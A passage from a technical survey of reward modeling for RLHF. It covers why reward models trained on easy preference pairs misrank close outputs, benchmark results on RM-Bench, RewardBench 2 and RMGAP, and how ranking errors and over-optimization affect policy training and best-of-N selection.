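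Always preferring the stronger model's answer worked worst. Six of the eight chat scores, four for each model, fell below the untrained model's, although Geng and colleagues succeeded with a similar rule. The last two rows of the table use the same pairs of answers and differ only in their labels. Gemma's answers also contained more emojis than Mistral's, and the models trained to prefer Gemma's answers picked up such habits. When GPT-4o-mini listed the main differences between the small Llama's answers before and after training, 23% were improvements in relevant qualities such as helpfulness, compared with 38% when the small Llama was trained on its own answers.

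Huang and Goyal also used the measure to select pairs, taking the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the best and worst of five answers. For the small Llama's own answers, this narrowed the reward gap by about 15% but cut the edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and nearly halved the difference in log-probability. The win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%, but it hardly changed for Llama-2-7B-Chat, perhaps because that model's answers were already very similar.

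DCRM is a crude measure because edit distance counts irrelevant differences as well as useful ones. Edit distance also grows with length, so DCRM favors pairs of short answers. The correlation comes from datasets that differ in who wrote the answers, which could affect the results in other ways. But in one test, similarity alone worked less well than similarity combined with a reward gap. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward difference from the measure and selected the most similar pairs of Llama-2-7B-Chat's own answers, the win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full measure.

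## What a reward model trained on easy pairs can say about close outputs

A reward model trained on easy pairs can rank close outputs correctly if they differ in the same ways as the easy pairs. It is unreliable when one output is better in one respect and worse in another, because easy pairs carry little information about how to weigh the two.

### Learning the wrong weights from correct labels

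Suppose the true reward depends only on polish and correctness, with each unit of polish adding 1 point and each unit of correctness adding 2. A reward model has to learn these weights from labels. If its score is a weighted sum of the two features, then fitting the Bradley-Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* explains.

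Now suppose that a strong model wrote the chosen answers and a weak one the rejected answers, and that in every pair the chosen answer is 3 units more polished and 1 unit more correct. The true gap is 5 points, so the labels are almost always right. Writing $w$ for the reward model's weights, $\Delta=(3,1)$ for the difference in features and $\eta$ for the step size, each correctly labeled pair changes the weights by

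$$\eta\,\sigma(-w\cdot\Delta)\,\Delta$$

Every training step lies along $(3,1)$, so weights that start at zero can only grow in that direction, which is $(0.95, 0.32)$ at unit length. The model therefore gives polish three times as much weight as correctness, although correctness matters twice as much as polish.

| Difference in polish and correctness | True difference in reward | Difference in the model's scores |
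|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), an easy pair | +5.0 | +3.16 |
| (0.1, 0.3), a close pair | +0.7 | +0.19 |
| (0.5, −0.4), a close pair | −0.3 | +0.35 |

The model ranks the first close pair correctly because one answer is both more polished and more correct. In the second pair, the model scores the more polished answer higher, although that answer is less correct and worse overall.

More training on the same pairs doesn't help, because the factor that scales the gradient, $\sigma(-w\cdot\Delta)$, falls from 0.5 to 0.007 once the model scores the chosen answer five points higher. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* uses the corresponding factor in DPO to argue for training on pairs with small implicit reward gaps, because the model can still learn from them.

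Unlimited data don't help either. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is lowest when the weights $a$ and $b$ satisfy $3a+b=5$. The true weights $(1,2)$ satisfy this equation, but so do $(1.5, 0.5)$ and even $(2,-1)$, which penalizes correctness. All of these solutions give every easy pair the same reward gap, so a test on held-out easy pairs can't distinguish them. Training from zero leads to $(1.5, 0.5)$, the solution with the smallest norm.

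The reward model ranks a pair wrongly whenever one answer is more polished but less correct, and the gap in correctness is between half and three times the gap in polish. The learned and true weights are 45 degrees apart, so the model would misrank 25% of close pairs if they were equally likely to differ in any direction.

Accuracy is lower still on near ties. When two answers are exactly tied but differ in content, the model always picks the more polished one. Suppose answers typically trade 0.5 units of polish for 0.25 of correctness, following a normal distribution. Suppose also that any true gap is added to this trade and split between the two features in proportion to their true weights. The model would then pick the better answer in about 59% of pairs with a gap of 0.3, 79% with a gap of 1, and nearly all with a gap of 5. Llama 2's reward models also became less accurate as the gap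 narrowed, but here the drop occurs without any labeling errors on the close pairs. This model is least reliable on pairs that are close in quality but different in content, which are also the most informative pairs to label.

### What variety and pretraining can fix

More varied easy pairs would help. If half of them differed by $(1,3)$ instead, a true gap of 7 points, the best weights would have to satisfy both $3a+b=5$ and $a+3b=7$, and only the true weights do.

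This solution depends on labellers occasionally picking the worse answer, which they would do in 0.67% of the first kind of pair and 0.09% of the second. This never happens if the labels come from a size rule that always favors the same model. Training from zero then gives both features equal weight, by symmetry, and the reward model still misranks the $(0.5,-0.4)$ pair, though only by 0.07 points. It would misrank 10% of close pairs in random directions instead of 25%.

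Labels on pairs where one answer is more polished and the other is more correct provide the missing information, but many are needed because labellers would pick the better answer in the $(0.5,-0.4)$ pair only 57% of the time.

A real reward model starts as a language model that already represents many properties of text, so training on easy pairs may only need to teach it how to score properties it can already detect. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct judged math better than 70-billion-parameter reward models built on Llama. Qwen's chat models are also strong at math. For math, the starting model mattered far more than the choice of preference data.

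A pretrained network detects length and formatting, which are often enough to separate easy pairs, as Curci and colleagues found with arithmetic answers. A reward model trained on those pairs could reach a low loss without checking any arithmetic. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises judging a reward model by its held-out accuracy, calibration and effects in use rather than treating its score as an absolute measure of quality. Held-out accuracy is a useful check only if some of the held-out pairs can't be separated by length or formatting.

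### Studies that change the training pairs

An early experiment with wide-gap pairs seems to favor them. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (*West-of-N*, 2024) trained a teacher model on half of the human comparisons in a dataset of Reddit summaries. They sampled new summaries from the SFT policy, had the teacher label pairs of them, and trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on equal parts human-labeled and teacher-labeled pairs. Each wide-gap pair contains the worst and best of N summaries, which gives the method its name.

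| Pairs added to the human data | Accuracy, all human test pairs (%) | Accuracy, confident human labels (%) | Win rate of its pick from 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| Two ordinary samples | 70.2 | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| Best of 64 against a random sample | 69.5 | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| Best of 64 against worst of 64 | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 |

For the last column, each reward model picked the best of 64 summaries from the SFT policy, and a separate judge model compared that summary with a single sample.

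Wide pairs helped, while ordinary pairs did slight harm, but label quality changed along with the gap. The teacher makes more mistakes on close pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with its labels more often when the pairs came from the extremes of a larger sample. Pace and colleagues suggest that close pairs might still be useful if people labeled them. They point to earlier work on summaries in which discarding low-confidence human labels made the reward model worse.

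The improved reward model also did no better than its teacher, which compared two summaries side by side and scored 72.5% on the same test. Wide pairs may just have been a good way to copy the teacher. If so, the new model would copy the teacher's errors too. A teacher with the weights $(0.95, 0.32)$ would choose the best and worst samples mainly by polish. If the samples varied equally in both features, its pairs would differ on average in the direction $(3,1)$, and the new reward model would learn the same wrong weights. Pace and colleagues prove that labels on the extremes are nearly always right, but they assume that the teacher's predictions are nearly right for every pair, which isn't true of a teacher that has learned a shortcut.

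Their test pairs were ordinary human comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how any of the reward models did on close ones.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, came closer to a controlled test because they removed label noise. They trained five reward models from the same 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model on the same prompts. The larger reward model ArmoRM labeled every pair and also defined the right answer in testing. The five models differed in the share of prompts for which the training pairs came from the policy itself, with the remaining pairs coming from UltraFeedback.

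| Prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| 25% | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 75% | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| All | 66.0 | 63.0 |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was right on 76.2% of such pairs but on only 58.7% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. Wrong labels can't explain the difference, because the labels were correct by construction. Training on the policy's own pairs raised accuracy on them by 7.3 points. Using them for half of the prompts gave 5.3 points of that gain and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by only 0.4 points.

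Transfer was also poor in the other direction. The reward model trained only on the policy's own pairs scored 13 points lower on UltraFeedback than the one trained on UltraFeedback, so training on one weak policy's outputs didn't make it better at comparing answers in general. This is good evidence that a reward model needs to be trained on the kind of answers it will score. It is weaker evidence about whether the gap between paired answers matters, because UltraFeedback pairs differ from the policy's own in their source as well as, usually, in the size of that gap.

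More recent work on pair difficulty mostly studies the order in which pairs are used in training. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labels difficult pairs less accurately, and that conventionally trained reward models also perform poorly on them. It therefore trains the reward model on easy pairs first and harder ones later. The reward models' poor performance could come from inaccurate labels or from features they never learned.

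*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) split its training data by the size of the gap between the two responses in each pair. It ran DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three groups, and the group with the widest gaps gave the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The policy trained on that group also ranked pairs more accurately during training, but pairs with wide gaps are easier to rank. The experiment tested policies and had no separate reward model. The paper still argues that pairs with narrow gaps are informative if they come after the easy ones in training.

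*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* reports a simulation in which the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. Reward models trained on comparisons between answers to different prompts picked much better answers from a large sample than those trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. But the pairs with wider quality gaps again had more accurate labels.

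None of these studies varies only the quality gap between paired answers and then tests on close pairs. Researchers could do this by sampling many answers to each prompt from one strong policy, building a wide-gap and a narrow-gap training set from them with equally accurate labels, training a reward model on each set, and testing both models on new close pairs. The test set would need many pairs in which each answer is better in a different way, because a reward model that gives the wrong weight to each quality can still rank the other pairs correctly.

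### Benchmarks that take away the easy cues

Benchmarks provide indirect evidence by testing reward models on answers that obvious cues can't separate. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write almost every answer, right or wrong, so a reward model couldn't score well just by favoring a stronger model's answers. For factual questions, they used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert errors into correct answers, and people checked both versions. For math and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety questions are a partial exception, because an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

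They then had GPT-4o produce three versions of each answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting. They compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one to measure how much style affects the ranking. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the reward models.

| Reward model | Right answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style |
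|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models tested, but it did worse than chance when the wrong answer was longer or better formatted. In that condition, its accuracy was 28.4% on math and 30.7% on code. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did worst when the right answer was longer or better formatted.

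One example closely resembles the case of polish and correctness. Asked about Schrödinger's cat, a model correctly wrote that it illustrates quantum superposition, and the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave this answer 4.48 points. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, a change 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error.

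The two answers in an RM-Bench pair usually come from the same model and are often worded similarly, but they differ greatly in quality because one is right and the other is wrong. The results therefore show that a reward model can miss a large difference in quality when that difference lies in a feature it weights too little.

Liu and colleagues also compared reward models that each started from a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model and were trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset. The one trained on HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons between answers from Bai and colleagues' own models, averaged 60.1%. The one trained on StackExchange answers averaged 56.9%, and those trained on Nectar and Chatbot Arena, which compare many different models, averaged 54.1% and 52.2%. One would expect this order if mixed sources encourage shortcuts, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and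 labellers.

*RewardBench 2* sets a harder task, in which the reward model has to find the one right answer among four. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and 20 models and some people wrote the answers. The wrong answers differ a good deal in how easy they are to spot:

- For the "focus" questions, a language model slightly rewrote the prompt, so the wrong answers respond to a different question. The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, found the right answer 98.4% of the time.
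- For factual questions, some wrong answers came from models told to make subtle errors, and two AI judges had to agree on which answers were accurate. The same reward model scored 84.6%.
- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checked whether each answer obeyed. The researchers confirmed that obeying hadn't made the right answer worse in other ways. The score was 66.3%.

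A reward model can be almost perfect at spotting off-topic answers and still miss a broken instruction in a third of cases, so success on obvious differences is weak evidence that it can detect subtle ones.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on two public collections of preference pairs. The Tülu 3 data worked better for factual questions, while a collection from the developers of the Skywork reward models worked better for focus and safety. Training on both gave a higher average than either alone for every starting model. This fits the idea that varied pairs constrain more of the weights, though combining the collections also provided more data.

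*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models score answers according to what the user wants. For each of 1,097 questions, frontier models wrote four answers that differed clearly in style, including formality, length and technical level. A model then wrote four versions of the question, each making a different answer the right choice. For a question about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give at a safety workshop for teenagers. Each version also has two paraphrases.

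With this design, a reward model can't beat chance by always preferring one style. If it ignored the question and always ranked the four answers in the same order, it would rank each pair correctly for one of the two matching questions and incorrectly for the other, so its pairwise accuracy would be exactly 50%. It would pick the best of the four answers 25% of the time.

The leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, had a pairwise accuracy of 69.97%. It picked the right answer out of four 49.16% of the time, and none of the 24 models tested exceeded 49.27%. Accuracy is lower with four answers because the right one has to score higher than all three others. If errors in the three comparisons were independent, this would happen only 34% of the time. The actual rate is higher because the errors tend to occur together, since a reward model that underrates the right answer will often score several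 others above it.

RMGAP's answers are meant to be equally good in general but to differ in how well they suit a request, so they resemble pairs that are close in quality but different in content. But the correct choice is much clearer than in an ordinary close pair, because the request was written to fit one answer. Zhou and Li tested existing reward models that had been trained on different data, so their results can't show whether training on easy pairs caused the errors.

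### From a fixed benchmark to the policy's current answers

A reward model's accuracy depends on the pairs it ranks. In the two-feature example, the same weights correctly rank every easy pair, 75% of close pairs in random directions, and about half of near ties. A benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but in reinforcement learning, as Razin and colleagues point out, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts. Those answers change as the policy learns, and this change made Tang and colleagues' preference model less accurate.

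A reward model can become less accurate on old pairs but more useful on new ones. In the *West-of-N* experiment, pairing the best of 64 samples with a random one lowered the reward model's accuracy on human test pairs by 1.4 points but improved the summaries it picked. When Pace and colleagues repeated the procedure with new samples from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, the reward model's accuracy gains on the human pairs shrank, but the summaries it picked got considerably better.

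The same problem affects comparisons between reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.55 between scores on RM-Bench and the trained policies' results on math, code and safety tasks, but they had only four reward models and the correlation wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

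Malik and colleagues had more data, and their results depend on how the developer uses the reward model. They had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The quality of the chosen answers on seven benchmarks correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. The policy doesn't change in this test, so the reward model never scores answers that training has pushed towards the reward model's errors.

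Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for PPO and found that the benchmark identified the poor ones but was little help in choosing among the rest. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring ones did much worse because they were built on a different model from the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own policy model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

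A developer could instead test the reward model directly on close pairs from the current policy, but this takes many labels. Suppose two reward models rank 58.7% and 66.0% of these pairs correctly, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment, and human labels on the pairs are right 65% of the time. If the label errors are independent of the models' errors, the models' rankings will match the labels on 52.6% and 54.8% of pairs. Detecting a difference that small with reasonable confidence would take about 4,000 labeled pairs for each model, or fewer if both models are tested on the same pairs and usually rank them the same way.

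Developers could reduce the cost of this test by planting checkable errors in the current policy's answers and varying the style separately, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The labels would be nearly certain, and the answers would be the policy's own apart from the edits. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes a strong policy makes on its own. A reward model that fails the test is therefore probably unreliable, but one that passes could still misjudge the policy's ordinary outputs.

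## How ranking errors among the best outputs affect training

A reward model trained on easy pairs may separate good answers from bad ones but rank the good ones poorly. How much this harms the policy depends on how strongly training favors high scores. If training favors them only weakly, the policy still gives a wide range of answers and mainly needs to avoid bad ones. As the pressure increases, almost all its answers come from those the reward model scores highest, so ranking errors among these largely determine how good the policy's answers are.

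### How optimization concentrates on the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated this effect from the formula for the best policy under a given reward. Suppose the reward model ranks all the reference model's answers to a prompt, from $u=0$ for the lowest score to $u=1$ for the highest. They assume that rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an answer's score equals its rank. The best policy then gives answers of rank $u$ with density

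$$p(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model. With $\beta=1$, the policy favors the top-ranked answer over the bottom-ranked one by a factor of 2.7. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000.

Now let $a(u)$ be the true rank of the answer that the reward model places at rank $u$. The trained policy's chance of beating a random answer from the reference model is

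$$\int_0^1 a(u)\,p(u)\,du$$

The reward model's mistakes don't affect the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, only how much quality the policy gains at that divergence. The table applies the formulas to a reward model that ranks every answer correctly and to others that reverse part of the ranking. Win rates are against the reference model.

| | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
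|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs from the top tenth by score | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.04 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Win rate, correct ranking | 58.2% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Win rate, worst half reversed | 56.6% | 89.8% | 99.0% |
| Win rate, best half reversed | 55.6% | 59.5% | 51.0% |
| Win rate, best tenth reversed | 58.2% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Win rate, worst nine-tenths reversed | 46.9% | 64.2% | 99.0% |

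Reversing the ranking of the best half of outputs lowers the win rate by less than 3 points at $\beta=1$ and by about 30 at $\beta=0.1$. With this reversed ranking, weakening the penalty makes the win rate rise and then fall while the reward model's scores keep rising, a pattern called over-optimization. A reward model that is accurate only on easy pairs could therefore be good enough for light tuning but fail under strong optimization.

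Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model can guide training well as long as it ranks the best answers correctly. The last row shows that this also depends on the penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, 37% of the policy's outputs still come from below the top tenth, so reversing the rest of the ranking does far more harm than reversing the top tenth.

These values of $\beta$ apply only when rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they don't correspond to the same settings in DPO or in training with an ordinary reward model. The theorem describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but real runs usually stop earlier.

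A complete reversal is an extreme error. If the reward model instead ranked the best half randomly, the loss would be half as large, and the win rate would level off at 75% without falling. A reward model that cannot tell close outputs apart limits how much the policy can improve, but the policy gets worse only if the reward model systematically scores worse answers higher.

The reward model from the earlier example, which gives polish three times as much weight as correctness, does have a systematic error, but training with it can still improve the policy. If polish and correctness are independent and normally distributed with equal variance among the reference model's answers, higher-scoring answers are still better on average. The policy then gains about 71% as much true reward as it would with the right weights at the same KL divergence. Its true reward falls only if the correlation between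 polish and correctness is below −0.71.

### Errors that do little harm, and some that help

Misranking two answers hardly affects policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, if both answers score below the policy's current average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed how this kind of training moves probability between answers. An answer that scores below the average generally loses probability, however far below it is.

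Errors on answers that the policy rarely gives also have little effect, even if training uses exact gradients instead of samples. But this guarantee weakens quickly, because the probability below which an answer counts as rare shrinks exponentially with training time. This fits the contrast between light and strong optimization, since a mistake about a rare, high-scoring answer may be harmless early in training but matter later.

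Underrating a fairly good answer can even speed up training. In one of the paper's simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, another has 0.8, and the rest have −1. If the 0.8 answer starts out much more likely than the best one, the policy first concentrates on it. Nearly all the policy's outputs then have the same reward, so it improves only slowly from there. When the reward model wrongly gives the 0.8 answer −1, the policy moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They assume that the answers have nothing in common, and a fairly good answer that resembles the best one may not slow training this way.

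A similar effect appeared in experiments that trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy constraints such as starting with a verb, two at a time. In some cases, the model learned only the easier constraint when it got half credit for satisfying one, but learned both when it was rewarded only for complete success. In other cases, half credit worked better.

Shang and colleagues then changed the usual accuracy measure to ignore a misranking if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since in theory such errors should not matter. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but it was still a poor predictor, as its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

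### What comparisons of great answers add

Comparisons of very good answers could teach a reward model to rank the best outputs. The policy rarely gives such answers before training, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. They used these answers to write rubrics rather than to train a reward model. A rubric is a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and an answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

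GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from each prompt alone. The researchers then showed it two answers and asked it to revise the rubric to tell them apart. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most varied version, 16 leading models supplied the answers, and in each round of revision GPT-4.1 compared the two that scored highest under the current rubric.

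Comparing two similar answers can reveal a criterion missing from the rubric. For one medical prompt, both answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot near the brain, and both scored 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric. Only one called for urgent imaging, so GPT-4.1 added that as a criterion. On the revised rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger, post-trained version of the model. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons. The last two columns show how often the rubrics' choice of the better answer in a pair matched GPT-4.1's. Qwen3-8B wrote the high-reward pairs and Qwen3-8B-Base the low-reward ones. All figures are percentages.

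| Answers used to revise the rubric | Wins, general prompts | Wins, health prompts | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 21.7 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

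The researchers counted ties as wrong, so the high-reward accuracies, though below 50%, aren't necessarily worse than guessing. For example, a rubric that tied on 30% of the pairs and had an accuracy of 49.2% would have ranked 70% of the remaining pairs correctly. Some of the improvement may come from longer rubrics producing fewer ties.

Great pairs improved accuracy mainly on high-reward answers, as the theory would suggest. Four great pairs raised accuracy by 8.9 points on high-reward answers and 2.7 points on low-reward ones. In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with only one pair soon peaked, then got worse, while those trained with the most varied rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

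But accuracy on high-reward pairs doesn't explain all of the gains. Adding diverse answers lowered this accuracy from 49.2% to 47.9%, yet the policy's win rates rose. On a second set of general prompts, the advantage of one great pair over one good pair was also only 0.3 points. Great answers contain more useful facts and advice, which GPT-4.1 could have turned into criteria even if the two answers hadn't been close in quality. None of the rubrics came from pairing a great answer with a weak one, so the results don't separate the effect of the answers' quality from the effect of the gap between them.

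Training an ordinary reward model on great answers worked less well. Zhang and colleagues sampled two answers to each health prompt from either the starting policy or Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled them with GPT-4.1, and trained reward models on the pairs. HealthBench is a medical benchmark that scores answers with expert-written rubrics.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Wins (%) | HealthBench score |
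|---|---|---|
| Policy's own answers | 26.8 | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4 | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7 | 0.303 |

The reward model trained only on Gemini's answers produced the worst policy by both measures. Combining the two sources doubled the number of pairs and raised the win rate but left the HealthBench score almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra pairs trained the reward model to favor superficial features that appeal to an AI judge. They note that much larger collections of other models' answers have produced good reward models, so their warning applies mainly to small datasets like theirs, which had about 5,000 pairs from each source.

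### Correct rankings with nearly equal scores

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still train the policy slowly. Policy-gradient methods raise an answer's probability according to how far its score is above the policy's average, so if the scores are nearly equal, the policy barely changes. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure this problem because it depends only on which answer scores higher, regardless of the size of the gap.

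Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by their variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two samples from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum. The result holds for true reward as well as for the reward model's own scores. Because the variance depends on which answers the policy gives, a reward model that trains one policy quickly can train another slowly.

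They tested this with the five reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own pairs and UltraFeedback pairs, plus a sixth that ranked outputs perfectly but compressed the differences between their true rewards. They put all the scores on a common scale so that arbitrary units wouldn't affect the comparison. The policy's true reward rose much more slowly with the sixth model than with less accurate ones. In the first few passes over the data, training with some of the less accurate models raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

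This advantage can be temporary. With longer training on an inaccurate reward model, the gains in true reward level off sooner and can reverse. After one pass, the correlation with improvement in true reward was 0.83 for variance alone and 0.94 for a measure that combined variance with accuracy, though both figures come from only a handful of reward models. In a separate test of public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised its scores the most, but that model was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest gain in true reward.

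Training on easy pairs might produce such flat scores, but this is an inference. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on UltraFeedback pairs and another only on the policy's own pairs. On the policy's outputs, the first model's scores had a variance of 0.314, compared with 0.630 for the second. The first had therefore learned to separate other models' answers better than the policy's. But this may be due to the source of the answers rather than the quality gap within each pair.

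In the example of polish and correctness, a reward model with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 gives the easy pairs the same five-point gap as the true weights of 1 and 2. But if the policy's outputs vary equally and independently in the two qualities, the model's scores have half the variance of the true rewards. Once the model has learned to separate the easy pairs, further training on them doesn't teach it to score closer answers further apart.

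There are also reasons to doubt the inference. The true reward's variance in the experiment was only 0.256, so the UltraFeedback-trained model's scores weren't flat by comparison. And a reward model that has learned a shortcut such as length will score outputs of different lengths very differently. Easy pairs could therefore produce scores that vary too little with correctness and too much with style, a problem that can't be detected from the total variance.

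### Keeping the reward model up to date

According to *RLHF Deciphered*, a reward model's scores become unreliable at the high end because it learns mostly from the initial policy's answers, few of which deserve high scores. Researchers usually study the resulting over-optimization in simulations where a large "gold" reward model, rather than people, labels the pairs and judges the policy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), larger reward models and more training data reduce over-optimization in these simulations but don't remove it.

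Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used such a simulation to test fresh labels over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered each of 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better answer. They then trained a new reward model and used it to train a policy with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some tests.

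In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, and it eventually became negative. In the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence, including when the reward model was trained only on the latest round's pairs. These reward models had no more data than the first one, so the improvement came from newer pairs. Because the policy returned to its starting point each round, the previous round's answers gave the reward model examples of what the new policy was likely to produce later in training.

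Combining the pairs from all rounds worked better still. By the fourth round, this gave the reward model four times as much data, so the extra benefit may have come from the amount of data rather than from keeping old pairs. When the researchers sampled from all rounds but used no more data than a single round provided, the result was only slightly better than using the latest pairs alone.

Restarting the policy was also important, because policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had over-optimized. In one version, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Most of the gain from fresh labels came within three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

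This is unusually direct evidence for comparing the current policy's own outputs, because each round adds new labels. But the gold model's labels had none of the noise that makes human labels on close pairs expensive, and the policies and reward models were tiny. The experiment also didn't test the same number of labels on pairs with wider gaps.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method meant to keep a reward model current without new labels. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as input. These are the internal activations the policy computes while processing an answer. At each step, R2M pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt and updates a small part of the reward model on them. Late in training, when the policy's answers had grown more alike, their scores often became nearly identical,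 so R2M includes a second loss term that spreads the scores apart.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with a policy-gradient algorithm called RLOO.

| Reward model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9 |
| Fixed | 28.4 |
| Updated scoring layer, no hidden states | 31.0 |
| R2M without the term that spreads scores | 32.3 |
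| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4 |
| R2M | 34.5 |

On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% after training with a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. The poor result with random noise suggests that the hidden states contain useful information.

The reward model supplies its own training labels, so updating it may reinforce its mistakes. Huang and colleagues argue that the term that spreads scores doesn't amplify noise on average, but they assume that errors are random and favor neither answer. Accuracy on UltraFeedback is also weak evidence of how well the updated reward model ranks close outputs of the trained policy. New human labels could correct systematic errors that don't show up in the hidden states.

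### How far to trust the top score

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy on it, by sampling $N$ answers and returning the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-$N$ selection, and it too depends mostly on the top of the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average quality of the selected answer as

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

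where $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers at score rank $u$. With 64 samples, 47% of the selected answers come from the top 1% by score. This is about as concentrated as the policy in Zhang and colleagues' theorem at $\beta=0.015$.

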